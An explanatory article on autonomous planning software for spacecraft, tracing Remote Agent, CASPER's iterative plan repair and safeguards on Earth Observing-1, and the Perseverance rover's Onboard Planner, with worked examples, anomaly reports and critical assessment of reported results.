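Deep Space 1 existed partly to expose problems like these. JPL's *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports* explain that even a technology's failure could be valuable if engineers worked out why it had failed. The reports describe the flight as a test "in a restricted case", meant to prepare for more ambitious experiments on later missions.

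Soon after the flight, Nayak and colleagues believed it had made NASA missions more willing to use highly autonomous software. But Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called the experiment a technological success but "a political disaster", and said that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since.

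## How CASPER repairs a plan while it is running

When a Remote Agent plan failed, Deep Space 1 had to wait in standby while the planner built a new one from scratch. Earth Observing-1 later used CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning), which keeps the existing plan and fixes the parts that no longer work. Engineers at JPL had developed CASPER for robotic spacecraft in general and then adapted it to the satellite.

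CASPER's method, iterative repair, came from work on the ground. *Scheduling and Rescheduling with Iterative Repair* (Zweben, Davis and colleagues, 1992) describes its use in preparing Space Shuttles for launch. The software started with a complete schedule that might contain mistakes and improved it step by step. JPL later used iterative repair in ASPEN, a planner for ground computers, and built CASPER around ASPEN's core.

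### The repair cycle

CASPER forecasts the state of each resource and device it tracks, but telemetry often differs from the forecast. Tran, Chien and colleagues report in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* that the instruments on Earth Observing-1 sometimes recorded several seconds longer than planned because the computer was short of processing time. When this happened, CASPER corrected its figure for free space on the data recorder and checked whether the rest of the plan still worked.

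The cycle below is simplified from two papers, *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2000) and *Iterative Repair Planning for Spacecraft Operations Using the ASPEN System* (Rabideau, Knight and colleagues).

```
repeat while the planner is running:
    add new goals and telemetry to the plan
    recompute the forecast
    list all conflicts
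    while conflicts remain and time is left:
        choose one conflict
        list the changes that might remove it
            (move, add, delete or re-detail an activity)
        choose one change by heuristic and apply it
        recompute the forecast and the list of conflicts
    give the executive the updated plan
```

Most updates don't require CASPER to repair the plan. In simulated tests by Chien and colleagues, CASPER received about 18,000 updates per run, mostly battery readings, and only 86 of them caused conflicts it had to deal with.

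Rabideau and colleagues define ten types of conflict. Some only mean the plan is unfinished, for example because an observation has no detailed steps yet. A bare list of goals therefore counts as a plan with many conflicts, so the same program can build a plan and repair one. Other types cover devices in the wrong state and broken timing rules, such as an instrument warming up too long before its use.

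Resource conflicts come in two types because resources behave differently. An activity uses power only while it runs, so only overlapping activities can contribute to a power shortage. Image data stays on the recorder after the camera stops, so any earlier image may have helped fill it.

The type of conflict determines which changes could help. For a full recorder, CASPER could move an image to another time, add a downlink to free space, or delete an image. For other conflicts, it might change a setting or re-detail an activity by replacing its steps with others that achieve the same result.

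Heuristics, or rules of thumb, rank the options. With ASPEN's standard heuristics, the planner usually tries moving an activity first, then adding one, and chooses deletion only a small percentage of the time. When it moves an activity, it looks for a start time that creates no new conflicts, but accepts one that creates a few if necessary. Engineers can set how often the planner follows each heuristic. The rest of the time, it uses another heuristic or chooses at random. This can help the search get out of a loop, since it keeps no record of failed attempts.

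### Three images and a short downlink

In this invented example, a satellite's recorder holds 60 gigabits and is full. A downlink from minute 10 to minute 20 should send 6 gigabits a minute and empty the recorder. The satellite will then take three images of 20 gigabits each: A (high priority) at minute 30, B (medium) at minute 50 and C (low) at minute 70. A second downlink of the same length begins at minute 100. The satellite passes over B's target again at minute 150, but has only one chance each to take A and C before the plan ends.

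The first downlink fails at minute 15, leaving 30 gigabits on the recorder. The table gives CASPER's forecast of the recorder's contents, in gigabits, as it repairs the plan.

| Plan | Minute 30 | Minute 50 | Minute 70 | After second downlink | Minute 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| After the failed downlink | 50 | 70 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| B moved to minute 150 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
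| C deleted | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

The first conflict is at minute 50, when the forecast passes 60. Images A and B contribute to it, but C does not because it comes later. CASPER's preferred repair is to move an activity, and B can wait until minute 150, so CASPER moves B.

The new forecast still has a conflict, now at minute 70. CASPER cannot move A or C, because neither target comes into view again. It cannot add a downlink, because no ground station is in view before minute 100. Its only remaining option is to delete A or C. Tran and colleagues note that on Earth Observing-1, CASPER could delete low-priority requests when a resource ran short. Under that rule, it deletes C. The forecast now stays within the limit, so the repair ends.

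The result depends on the order of the choices. If CASPER had deleted B at the first step instead of moving it, the recorder would still have overflowed at minute 70, and the satellite would have lost both B and C. This could happen even when a better repair is available, because CASPER occasionally chooses deletion when it uses the standard heuristics.

### The commit window

A planner that works while the spacecraft is acting could change an activity that has already begun. Suppose the camera is due to start taking image A in 6 seconds and a repair takes 8 seconds. The planner might decide to reschedule A but deliver the new plan 2 seconds after the camera has started.

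CASPER prevents this with a commit window, a short period before an activity starts that typically lasts several seconds, according to Chien and colleagues. The executive locks every activity that falls within the window, so the planner can no longer move it, delete it or alter its settings. With a 10-second window, A would already be locked, and CASPER would repair the rest of the plan around it.

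The window works only if the planner also finishes each repair within those 10 seconds. Otherwise, an activity that was 12 seconds away when the repair began could start before the repair ended. A slower computer therefore needs a longer window, unless the planner stops early and leaves some conflicts unresolved. The executive locks no more activities until the repair is finished, so none becomes locked while the planner might still change it.

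The drawback is that CASPER cannot change a locked activity in response to new information. If the recorder fills up 5 seconds before a scheduled image, CASPER cannot cancel the image, and only the checks in the executive and the flight software can still stop it. Chien and colleagues suggest that different kinds of activity could have different windows, or that the planner could be allowed to adjust an activity's settings after it is too late to move it. When they wrote the paper, they had concentrated on the simpler version.

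The prototype also could not interrupt an activity halfway, because its model did not predict what state that would leave the spacecraft in. Engineers had to split long activities into shorter ones to give the planner more opportunities to react.

### Continuous repair against batch planning

Remote Agent was a batch planner, so it planned one period at a time and started each new plan from a forecast of how the last would end. Chien and colleagues say it took about four hours to produce a three-day plan. This wait was a problem, and the forecast, made hours ahead, could also be wrong by the time the new plan started.

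To measure the difference, they simulated 80 hours of work by a proposed comet lander. It had to drill for samples and heat some of them in two ovens, each with a 50% chance of failing during the run. They compared CASPER with a planner that stopped all work after a failure and started again from scratch, and with a single plan that never changed. They tested each method both with best-guess estimates of durations and resource use and with pessimistic ones. These are the averages per run:

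| Method | Estimates | Science goals completed | Invalid commands | Seconds to a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | Best guess | 24.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| CASPER | Pessimistic | 15.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Replanning from scratch | Best guess | 16.9 | 22.1 | 17.1 |
| Replanning from scratch | Pessimistic | 10.6 | 13.8 | 23.1 |
| One fixed plan | Best guess | 2.7 | 61.3 | None |
| One fixed plan | Pessimistic | 1.7 | 48.2 | None |

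The goal counts call for some caution because the paper says the simulation began with 24 goals but credits CASPER with an average of 24.7. It also gives replanning from scratch an overall average of 6.7 goals, which must be a misprint for 13.7 if the separate figures are right. The fixed plan is also a poor stand-in for a real ground team, because it kept putting samples into broken ovens. Ordinary fault protection or the next contact with Earth would probably have stopped that.

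CASPER's advantage over replanning from scratch is more convincing, since both methods reacted to the same kinds of trouble. Pessimistic estimates reduced CASPER's invalid commands by about one per run, but also reduced the number of goals it completed by more than a third. Cautious estimates similarly limit how much Curiosity's planners can get done, and a planner that can fix its mistakes quickly needs such estimates less.

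These speeds came from a workstation with a 359 MHz processor. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) report in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* that planning took tens of minutes on Earth Observing-1. In flight, CASPER's speed therefore mattered less than its ability to let the satellite carry on with the unaffected parts of its plan.

CASPER usually keeps more of the old plan than Remote Agent, which abandoned the rest of its plan after a serious failure. CASPER changes only the activities involved in a conflict, so image A and the second downlink stayed where they were in the example above. However, one repair may create another conflict, so the changes can spread.

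CASPER also chooses exact start times, whereas Remote Agent allowed a range. This makes resource use easier to calculate, but even a short delay can create a conflict that CASPER has to repair.

CASPER gives up some guarantees so that it can change plans quickly. Rabideau and colleagues concede that it may never try some combinations of changes and may retry ones that did not help. It can therefore run out of time even when a valid plan exists, and it is not guaranteed to find the best one. In their experience, such guarantees were not worth the memory and computing time they would have required.

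CASPER is also poor at using resources that unexpectedly become available. Suppose image A compresses unusually well and takes up 10 gigabits instead of 20. The recorder would then have room for image C at minute 70, but CASPER has already deleted C. The missing image breaks no constraint, so the repair loop does not restore it. Chien and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the prototype and were developing ways to improve plans that had no conflicts, but they left that feature out of the version for Earth Observing-1.

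Rabideau, Chien and McLaren (2009), in *Tractable Goal Selection with Oversubscribed Resources*, later tested a simpler program. It goes through the goals in order of priority and accepts each one that fits with those already accepted, so a high-priority goal always takes precedence over any number of lower-priority ones. It keeps the rejected goals and can bring one back if another goal is withdrawn or more storage becomes available. Because the program does not search, engineers can calculate its maximum running time. Rabideau and colleagues say that spacecraft engineers preferred this predictability.

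The program cannot move anything, though. In the example, it would have rejected both B and C after the failed downlink, since it could not shift B to minute 150. Once A turned out to be small, it could have restored B at minute 50, but C still would not have fit.

### Fitting CASPER onto Earth Observing-1

Earth Observing-1's processor ran at about 8 million instructions per second, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 million for a desktop computer of the time. CASPER shared half of the processor's capacity with the executive and the image analysis software, and had only 40 MB of memory for its code and working data.

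The program itself originally took up 12 MB. Tran and colleagues describe how engineers cut it to 5 MB, doing much of the work for a smaller satellite mission, Three Corner Satellite, that had even less memory to spare. They removed about 3 MB by taking out features the flight did not need:

- search methods that back up and try earlier choices again
- the software for improving plans that already work
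- connections to a graphical display
- unused heuristics
- tools for modelling unusually complex resources

They saved roughly another 3 MB by rewriting parts of the standard C++ library, which had filled the program with near-identical copies of the same code. The replacements were smaller but slower. For example, the original needed about 10 comparisons to find an item among 1,000, while the replacement searched through a simple list and might need hundreds. The slowdown was significant on such a slow processor, but they accepted it because the code had to fit in memory.

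Operators could send only about 300 KB a day to the satellite, so engineers compressed the complete autonomy software from 9 MB to 1.5 MB. This cut the estimated upload time from 30 days to 5.

The plans were also too large for CASPER's working memory. A week's work included about 100 observations, each made up of more than 78 activities, or some 7,800 in total. Planning them all in detail would have needed 224 MB, and CASPER had 32 MB. The team therefore decided to outline the week and fill in the details only for the near future. In 2004 it intended to detail the next 24 hours, but if the activities were spread evenly over the week, one day of them would have used all 32 MB. Chien and colleagues reported in 2005 that CASPER planned about six hours ahead in detail, which used about 16 MB, although they also mentioned a one-day window. CASPER deleted finished activities to free memory for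 new ones.

Engineers had to monitor CASPER through status messages limited to 248 bytes, sent once a minute on average. The team used them to record which conflict CASPER had chosen, what it had changed, and which readings had differed from its forecast. With the same starting conditions, engineers could use these records to repeat a repair on a ground computer.

The records did not include the options CASPER had rejected or the heuristics it had used. Separate log files listed the options, but operators had to request each file individually and sometimes piece it together from several contacts. Tran and colleagues admit that if CASPER got stuck in an endless loop, they could not tell where in the program it was.

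## Safeguards and anomalies on Earth Observing-1

CASPER flew as part of the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, a software package that engineers began testing on Earth Observing-1 in 2003, more than two years after launch. The package also contained an executive called the Spacecraft Command Language (SCL) and programs that analysed images on board. An image could therefore lead to a new goal, and CASPER could plan activities to meet it and SCL could carry them out before anyone on Earth had seen the image.

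### From a lava flow to a new goal

Chien and colleagues use Mount Etna as an example. Operators sent up a list of targets to watch, and CASPER scheduled an image of the volcano with Hyperion, an instrument that records 220 spectral bands. The onboard computer was too slow to analyse them all, so the software copied 12 bands from the data recorder into memory and searched them for spots hot enough to be fresh lava. If the software found new activity, it gave CASPER a goal to photograph the volcano again on a later pass. If it found none, the satellite did not have to send the image down. Other programs detected clouds, floods, and the freezing and thawing of lakes and sea ice.

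According to NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, this cut the time needed to react to an event from several days to several hours. Previously, scientists had to wait for the image to reach them, analyse it, and ask for another at a weekly planning meeting.

The software had limited freedom. Operators had to upload the follow-up observation before the detection program ran, so the software decided only whether to use an option that people had prepared. CASPER also took the times of passes and the pointing angles from a table calculated on the ground, and people still ranked the targets by priority. Scientists wanted a detection to trigger images on the next five passes, but that required predicting the satellite's position weeks ahead. A two-week prediction could be wrong by a couple of seconds, a significant error for an image that takes only eight seconds.

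The detection programs were mostly simple threshold tests and could be wrong. In ground tests, clouds or heavy smoke sometimes caused the flood detector to fail. A false alarm would usually have wasted only one image, because the new goal was just to take another picture of the kind the satellite took every day.

### Two hazards and four layers of checks

Before the flights, specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems studied the commands the software would send and listed the ways they could cause damage. For each hazard, the team considered safeguards in ground procedures, CASPER, SCL and the satellite's own flight software. Tran and colleagues say it put in place every safeguard that took reasonable effort. They give two examples:

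| Layer | Instrument left on too long | Open instrument covers facing the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Ground procedures | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command within the time limit | Check where the satellite points whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plan the "on" and "off" commands together, within the limit | Plan turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Time the instrument and switch it off if it stays on too long | Refuse to start a turn while the covers are open |
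| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Put the satellite into a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

Hyperion could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. If CASPER planned to switch it off after 10 minutes but the command never arrived, SCL's timer would trigger another "off" command. If SCL had crashed, fault protection would still shut Hyperion down. Fault protection also monitored the instrument's temperature, so it could catch overheating even if someone had entered the wrong time limit in the other layers.

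The safeguards against Sun exposure were probably less independent, since CASPER, SCL and fault protection all needed data on whether the covers were open, and one stuck sensor could have given all three a false reading.

SCL also checked before each command that the satellite had enough power and that the battery would keep a safe margin. The team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, according to Chien and colleagues. This was an efficient way to make both programs enforce the same rules, but an error in CASPER's model could be copied into the check meant to catch it.

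Operators could use the software bridge to cut off the autonomy software, but the bridge did not check individual commands. The flight software handled commands from the bridge like live commands from the ground, and fault protection could reject either.

SCL's checks in this chain had gaps. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, explain that the team originally gave SCL a much larger set of safety constraints. Checking them on the slow processor delayed urgent commands, so instruments came on late and stayed on too long, and the team reduced the set. NASA JPL adds that it omitted several checks for time-critical commands, which SCL then issued much as an ordinary command sequence would. The planner's constraints and fault protection still applied to those commands.

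None of these vetoes could stop the software from using too much processor time. On 19 November 2003, a new task used so much during imaging that a memory-maintenance task missed its eight-second deadline. The processor reset, and the satellite's fault protection switched off the data recorder that contained the processor, erasing the autonomy software and its logs. The team could not reproduce the reset on the ground and worked out this explanation by reading the code.

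The damage went no further because the autonomy software ran on the recorder's processor instead of the main flight computer. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues describe this as a major safety advantage in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, since a software failure would generally mean losing only some images.

### Four anomalies in flight

Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies in detail. Hardware failure caused none of them.

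On 1 April 2004, engineers were testing whether an image of Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, could trigger a follow-up. After the satellite took the picture, the software had to copy the 12 bands into memory. A program that identified snow, water, ice and land was to run immediately afterwards, and a cloud detector an hour later. The copying succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's timekeeping caused SCL to time out while waiting for confirmation and record the copying as a failure.

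CASPER now had a conflict because both programs needed the copied data. It had already locked the surface classifier, which was inside the commit window, and sent it to SCL. SCL blocked it because the copying had apparently failed. The cloud detector was still an hour away, so CASPER could delete it from the plan. The satellite was never in danger, but neither program ran, and NASA JPL lists the test as failed. Tran and colleagues suggest checking several database records before declaring a failure, but they do not say whether anyone made this change.

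They count the episode as evidence that the layers worked, since SCL stopped a command that CASPER could no longer withdraw. The mechanism did work, but it acted on false information, and running an image classifier on missing data would hardly have endangered the satellite.

The next case, on 15 July 2004 (14 July in NASA JPL's account), involved a mistake in SCL's model. The satellite was due to send its stored images to a ground station and then clear the recorder. SCL required the transceiver's voltage and current to be at the right level before switching it on, but those readings were valid only once it was on. The downlink therefore did not start. SCL then correctly prevented the recorder from being cleared, because the images were still on it.

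Operators were in contact with the satellite at the time, saw that no data was arriving, and started the downlink manually. They recovered all the data. Testing had not exposed the mistake because the ground testbed had no transceiver, and its simulator always gave the readings of one that was already on. The team removed the constraint.

On 31 January 2005, operators held an unscheduled contact and switched the transceiver on without going through CASPER. The next contact in CASPER's plan also began by switching the transceiver on, but CASPER's model only allowed changes from "off" to "on" or from "on" to "off". Because the transceiver was already on, this step created a conflict, which CASPER resolved by deleting the planned contact.

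The operators switched the transceiver off after they finished, which removed the conflict hours before the planned contact. CASPER still did not restore the contact, because adding an activity too close to its start time is risky, and the satellite missed the contact. Tran and colleagues attribute the anomaly to human intervention, while NASA JPL classifies it as a modelling error. Modelling error seems the better description, since unscheduled contacts are normal in satellite operations and the model should have allowed for them.

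The team again removed the constraint, after concluding that this posed no risk to the satellite. It had also considered having CASPER wait to resolve conflicts that were not yet urgent, which would have given this conflict time to disappear, but that feature was still experimental. It is uncomfortable that a planner could delete a contact with the people supervising it, though on this satellite they could still arrange a contact themselves, as they had just done.

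The mildest of the four anomalies occurred on 26 February 2005, after the satellite imaged an area in Peru. SCL sent a command to close the cover of the satellite's other main camera, the Advanced Land Imager, and the cover closed. But the processor was unusually busy and the flight software's tasks took priority over SCL, so SCL did not process the new reading in time and sent the command again.

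This did no harm, because closing a closed cover has no effect, and the only result was a warning for operators to investigate. Repeating a command to turn by ten degrees would have turned the satellite twice as far as intended. Tran and colleagues propose using two readings where they exist. Hyperion's covers, for example, had one sensor value for open or closed and another for how far they had opened. When Tran and colleagues wrote their paper, the team was still looking for the cause of the processor load.

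### More serious planning failures

NASA JPL describes ten further anomalies, one of which caused much greater losses. On 21 February 2005, while handling an overlap between two observations, CASPER left the satellite in an abnormal state that it could not correct. All later observations conflicted with that state, so CASPER deleted them. Operators realised something was wrong when contacts brought down no new images. They stopped the software, but the satellite had already lost 11 observations.

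No check prevented this because an empty plan breaks no safety rule. The team considered adding a program to detect when the satellite had been in an abnormal state for too long and prompt CASPER to correct it. The team decided that this would change too much of the system and patched the scheduling code instead.

A similar anomaly occurred on 19 June. While again separating two overlapping observations, CASPER committed to opening the instrument covers without a matching activity to close them. It then deleted later observations but left in a command to turn the satellite back towards Earth. The satellite would have turned with its covers open, the second hazard in the table. SCL found the covers open and closed them before allowing the turn. That also returned the satellite to a normal state, so CASPER could schedule observations again.

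This is stronger evidence for layered checks than any of the four anomalies above, because the executive corrected a real and potentially dangerous mistake by the planner. It also suggests that the patch after the February failure had not covered every way overlapping observations could go wrong.

SCL could also let through a command it should have blocked if its information was wrong. On 11 August 2004, SCL stopped the data recorder a couple of seconds before the instruments had finished, although it had a rule against doing so. CASPER had scheduled the two commands so close together that SCL's database did not yet have the instruments' correct state. The team fixed this by scheduling the recorder's command later.

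The checks were better at protecting the satellite than at keeping it productive. Tran and colleagues say that errors in the models of the satellite were the most common type of anomaly, and a wrong model can cause a safeguard to block useful work. Removing the two transceiver constraints was reasonable because neither was protecting anything and both had stopped the satellite from communicating. Removing constraints would be a poor general remedy, though, because one that blocks useful work may also be preventing damage. The team could also tolerate these mistakes because it was in contact with the satellite several times a day. On a deep-space mission with one contact a week, a refused downlink could delay the data by a week.

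### What the experiment achieved and saved

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment met its formal goals in May 2004, after completing each of four tasks successfully five times: taking an image, sending it to the ground, deciding whether to keep it, and choosing a follow-up. By January 2005 it was running the satellite full-time. NASA JPL counted about 25 anomalies over 22 months, many of them minor. Four led to lost observations. One of these was the failure that lost 11, so the four together lost at least 14. By July 2005, more than 3,000 images had been taken under the software's control.

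The best-known result is a hundredfold increase in "science return". The team calculated this by comparing the amount of data the satellite collected about volcanoes, ice and floods with the amount it needed to send down.

| Subject | Data collected (MB) | Data sent down (MB) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 33,750 | 294 | 115 |
| Ice | 38,100 | 304 | 125 |
| Floods | 25,500 | 239 | 106 |
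| Total | 97,350 | 837 | 116 |

The ratio measures how efficiently the satellite used its radio link. Scientists did not necessarily learn a hundred times as much, and a short summary of a lava flow cannot replace the full image for every purpose. This efficiency matters more for a probe at Jupiter, where every megabyte is hard to send, than for a satellite in low Earth orbit.

NASA JPL also used the ratio to estimate the software's value in dollars. It valued the satellite's ordinary images at $2.4 million a year, assumed that the software made them ten times as valuable, and calculated a gain of $108 million over five years. The figure is unconvincing because nobody had shown that customers would pay ten times as much.

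The savings in running costs are more believable, though every estimate came from people working on the mission. Sherwood and colleagues' paper on operational lessons reports an early estimate from the mission manager of a fall in annual labour costs from $2.5 million to $1 million. NASA JPL later reported a fall from $3.6 million to $1.6 million and, again relying on the mission manager, credited the software with about half of the reduction. The satellite's operations team then estimated the cost of each planning job with and without the software. In their later paper, Sherwood and colleagues give the totals as $1.94 million without it and $920,000 with it, a saving of about $1 million a year. They also report that actual operations from October 2005 to February 2006 stayed within the lower budget.

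Not all of this saving came from giving the satellite more authority. About $420,000 of it was in choosing observations, a job that ASPEN, the ground planner, had partly taken over from people. The rest came from automating scheduling and command preparation on the ground, and from sending the satellite goals instead of detailed command sequences. Automatic uploads also reduced the need for weekend staff.

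The software continued to operate Earth Observing-1 until 2017 and issued about 3 million commands, according to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*. The project's website, run by NASA JPL, lists a total of 67,104 images and 1,470 "science scenarios", of which 257 produced a positive trigger. Reacting to its own discoveries was therefore a small part of the satellite's work. For most of those 13 years, the software mainly scheduled observations requested from the ground.

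## The planner that runs the Perseverance rover's day

JPL began work on a planner for a Mars rover in 2016, while CASPER was still running Earth Observing-1. The Perseverance rover landed in February 2021 and followed fixed command sequences for more than two years. On 5 October 2023 it switched to the new software, the Onboard Planner (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). The mission calls the planner and its ground tools together "Simple Planner".

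### Why the rover sat idle

Perseverance's operators, like Curiosity's, planned with cautious estimates, so the rover often sat idle while awake or kept a motor warm longer than necessary. Chien explains that the rover uses more power when awake than its nuclear generator supplies, so it drains its battery and has to nap during the day to recharge. The generator's output also falls every year.

Cautious forecasts also led planners to leave out work. On Curiosity's sol 1170, for example, planners could not keep the predicted battery charge above the required minimum, so they postponed or dropped the disposal of a rock sample and cut back the weather measurements (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*).

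### How the planner builds a schedule

Ground operators now send a plan file instead of a master sequence. The file lists activities in order of priority and gives each one's allowed start times, required resources, and dependencies on other activities. For example, taking pictures of the rover's new surroundings may depend on the drive having finished.

The planner schedules activities one at a time, highest priority first. For each one, it takes the permitted start times and removes any that would break a constraint, for example because the battery would fall too low or another activity needs the same equipment. If any times remain, the planner schedules the activity at one of them and moves on to the next. It never changes an earlier choice.

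This can make the rover miss an activity. Suppose an hour-long rock measurement may start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, and a cloud picture, which needs the same mast, must start between 10:00 and 10:30. If the planner puts the measurement at 10:00, the picture no longer fits, although there would have been time for both with the picture first. CASPER could have moved the measurement, but the Onboard Planner leaves the picture out. Operators therefore have to consider the order in which it will place activities.

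In return, the planner is fast. It shares a 133 MHz processor with about 90 other tasks, and Gaines reports that a scheduling cycle averaged six seconds in the first year. Remote Agent took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan, though it also had to work out many of the activities itself.

Heating is the most complicated part of the job. Motors and instruments must be warm before use, and warming them takes longer in the cold morning, so the planner cannot calculate how much heating an activity needs until it has chosen a time. To simplify the problem, it divides the day into intervals of 10 or 15 minutes, treats the temperature as constant within each one, and looks up the heating time in a table. An earlier design used a search to calculate the time, but the team removed it to guarantee that the calculation would always finish. If two activities use the same motors, the planner can heat the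 motors once and keep them warm in between.

The planner also decides when the rover sleeps and wakes. Some heaters can run while the computer is off, so the rover can sometimes warm a device before waking to use it.

### When the schedule changes

A separate program, the plan controller, acts as the executive. About once a second, it compares the schedule with what is happening. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller can start it early. If the activity is not ready at its scheduled time, the controller can delay it, for example while a motor warms up. If the delay gets too long, the controller vetoes the activity and leaves the planner to find another time.

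These adjustments do not need a new schedule. The planner makes one only when:

- a new plan begins
- the rover wakes up
- an activity fails, or the controller vetoes or aborts it
- an activity ends much earlier or later than scheduled
- a timer runs out, which happens hourly while the rover is awake

The team limited rescheduling partly to protect driving. The planner has a higher priority than the navigation software so that it can reschedule during a drive, but each calculation may delay navigation.

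Like CASPER, the planner has a commit window, but its length is fixed. Engineers built a model that predicted how long each calculation would take, which would have allowed a shorter window late in the day, when fewer activities remain. They decided the gain did not justify the extra software and testing. The controller still recovers some of the lost time, because it can start an activity early if the planner finishes before the window ends.

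### A day in which the first activity ends early

In this invented example, Perseverance has to study a rock, drive to a new site and photograph it, then contact an orbiter at 15:30. Ground controllers have also listed an optional film of dust devils, and they require the battery to be at least 60% charged when the plan ends the next morning. Each activity takes the same amount of time under both methods.

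| Activity | Fixed sequence | Planner's first schedule | Result with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the rock | 10:00–11:00, then idle until 11:45 | 10:00–11:30 | 10:00–11:00 |
| Drive | 11:45–13:25, then idle until 14:00 | 11:30–13:30 | 11:10–12:50 |
| Take pictures | 14:00–14:20, then idle until 14:30 | 13:30–14:00 | 12:50–13:10 |
| Film dust devils | Not included | Left out | 13:10–13:25 |
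| Go to sleep | 14:30 | 14:00 | 13:25 |

At 10:00 the planner leaves out the film because including it would drain the battery to 59%. It schedules the wheel heaters to come on at 10:55 and run for 35 minutes.

The rock study ends at 11:00, half an hour early. The controller cannot start the drive yet because the wheel motors have been heating for only five minutes. The early finish triggers a new schedule. The motors are warmer than predicted and need only ten more minutes, so the planner moves the drive to 11:10. The rover will be awake 20 minutes less than first forecast, which saves enough energy to include the film and still end at 61%.

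The drive takes 100 minutes instead of the expected 120, so the planner runs again at 12:50. If the commit window is one minute long, the planner cannot schedule the pictures before 12:51. The calculation takes only six seconds, though, and the controller then starts the pictures immediately.

Under the fixed sequence, the rover would be awake for four and a half hours and idle for 90 minutes of that time. With the planner, it is awake for just under three and a half hours, idles for ten minutes and makes an extra film.

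Removing spare time also makes a plan easier to disrupt. If the rock study ran long, it could push the drive past its latest permitted start, so Chien recommends setting a cut-off for the activities before the drive. Heated activities have a similar problem when their start times can move by less than 15 minutes. For these, the planning tool on the ground adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, but this wakes the rover sooner and keeps the heaters on longer.

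### What the planner may and may not change

The first release could only stretch, shrink and shift activities, and had to keep them in order. A second release added reordering, longer drives and optional activities. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, and Gaines describe the resulting division of authority:

| Matter | What the ground sets | What the software on the rover may do |
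|---|---|---|
| Content of activities | The commands, as sequences | Start or stop the sequences |
| Timing | The permitted times | Choose a time within them |
| Order | Dependencies between activities | Reorder activities within those constraints |
| Optional activities | The list to choose from | Run them if time and energy allow |
| Drives | The route's goals and a latest end time | Start early and so drive for longer |
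| Heating | Tables of temperatures and heating times | Start, extend, shorten or combine heating |
| Sleeping and waking | Limits on battery charge | Choose the times |
| Communication windows | All of them | Nothing |

The mission told its scientists that the planner would adjust only the timing of their activities and that they would still control the content. They do control the commands, but the planner has slightly more authority than this suggests. It can leave out an optional activity, and even a mandatory one will not happen if no permitted time remains.

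The extra driving comes from starting early. A rover with orders to drive as far as it can until 13:30 will go 40 metres further if it starts 20 minutes early and moves at two metres a minute. The drive's command sequence can still stop the rover if the battery runs too low. The planner was also designed to extend an activity until time or energy ran out, and Parjan and Gaines expected the second release to use this ability. Waldram lists "expanding activities" among the features that the mission has not used and will not use, because their value did not justify the cost of testing and supporting them. Another feature on that list would have let the planner choose between alternative versions of an activity.

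Hardware sometimes limits what the planner can schedule. Switching the sample-handling arm's heater on or off puts a mechanical load on the arm and can disturb its force measurements. Operators therefore keep the rover awake through several activities, even when the planner would have scheduled sleep.

The planner has to work through the rover's existing flight software. The same program handles sleep requests from the planner and from the ground, and checks that the rover will be awake for its communication windows. Other checks apply the rules that already guarded against human mistakes to the planner's heating and activities, and fault protection monitors temperature, power and battery charge.

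Some other programs on Perseverance have authority that the planner lacks. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoNav, which finds a safe path during a drive, and AEGIS, which picks rocks for one of the instruments to examine. The planner can decide when a sequence using AEGIS starts, but it cannot choose the rock.

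### Results after two years

By 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, more than 90% of the sols since its introduction. Chien counts 10,688 scheduling cycles and 11,864 activities requested by people. The rover drove 17.4 km in that time and collected eight rock cores. By December, according to Chien, the planner had carried out more than 400 plans covering more than 700 sols.

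Those totals show that the mission relied on the planner, but they don't measure how much more it helped the rover achieve. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports on a paper that puts the gain in science productivity at more than 10%. That is the best overall figure so far, and the team's earlier counts suggest where some of the gain came from.

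In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, the team found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the activities that operators on the ground had directly requested. Many of these optional activities were atmospheric observations. In one case, the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day for seeing them.

The 96% figure is also a sign that operators' forecasts are still too cautious. These activities run only if the rover has resources to spare, and it nearly always does. Waldram acknowledges that operators have found it hard to use all the energy they save, because their models predict a lower battery charge than the rover reaches. Some of the saved energy is wasted because the planner keeps the computer on when the battery is almost full. This prevents overcharging but uses more energy than getting rid of the surplus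 through resistors would.

Early starts added nearly 800 metres of driving in the first year, and up to 75 metres to a single drive, according to Gaines. The rover had driven about 13 km under the planner by late January 2025, so the increase was probably 6 or 7%.

The planner also improved some of the data. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, has an ideal temperature range, and cautious heating often left it too warm. The planner can start heating later and take the measurement as soon as the instrument is ready. But Waldram also lists SHERLOC among the instruments that tolerate flexible heating poorly, because its temperature limits are so tight. The improvement therefore depends on operators restricting the planner carefully.

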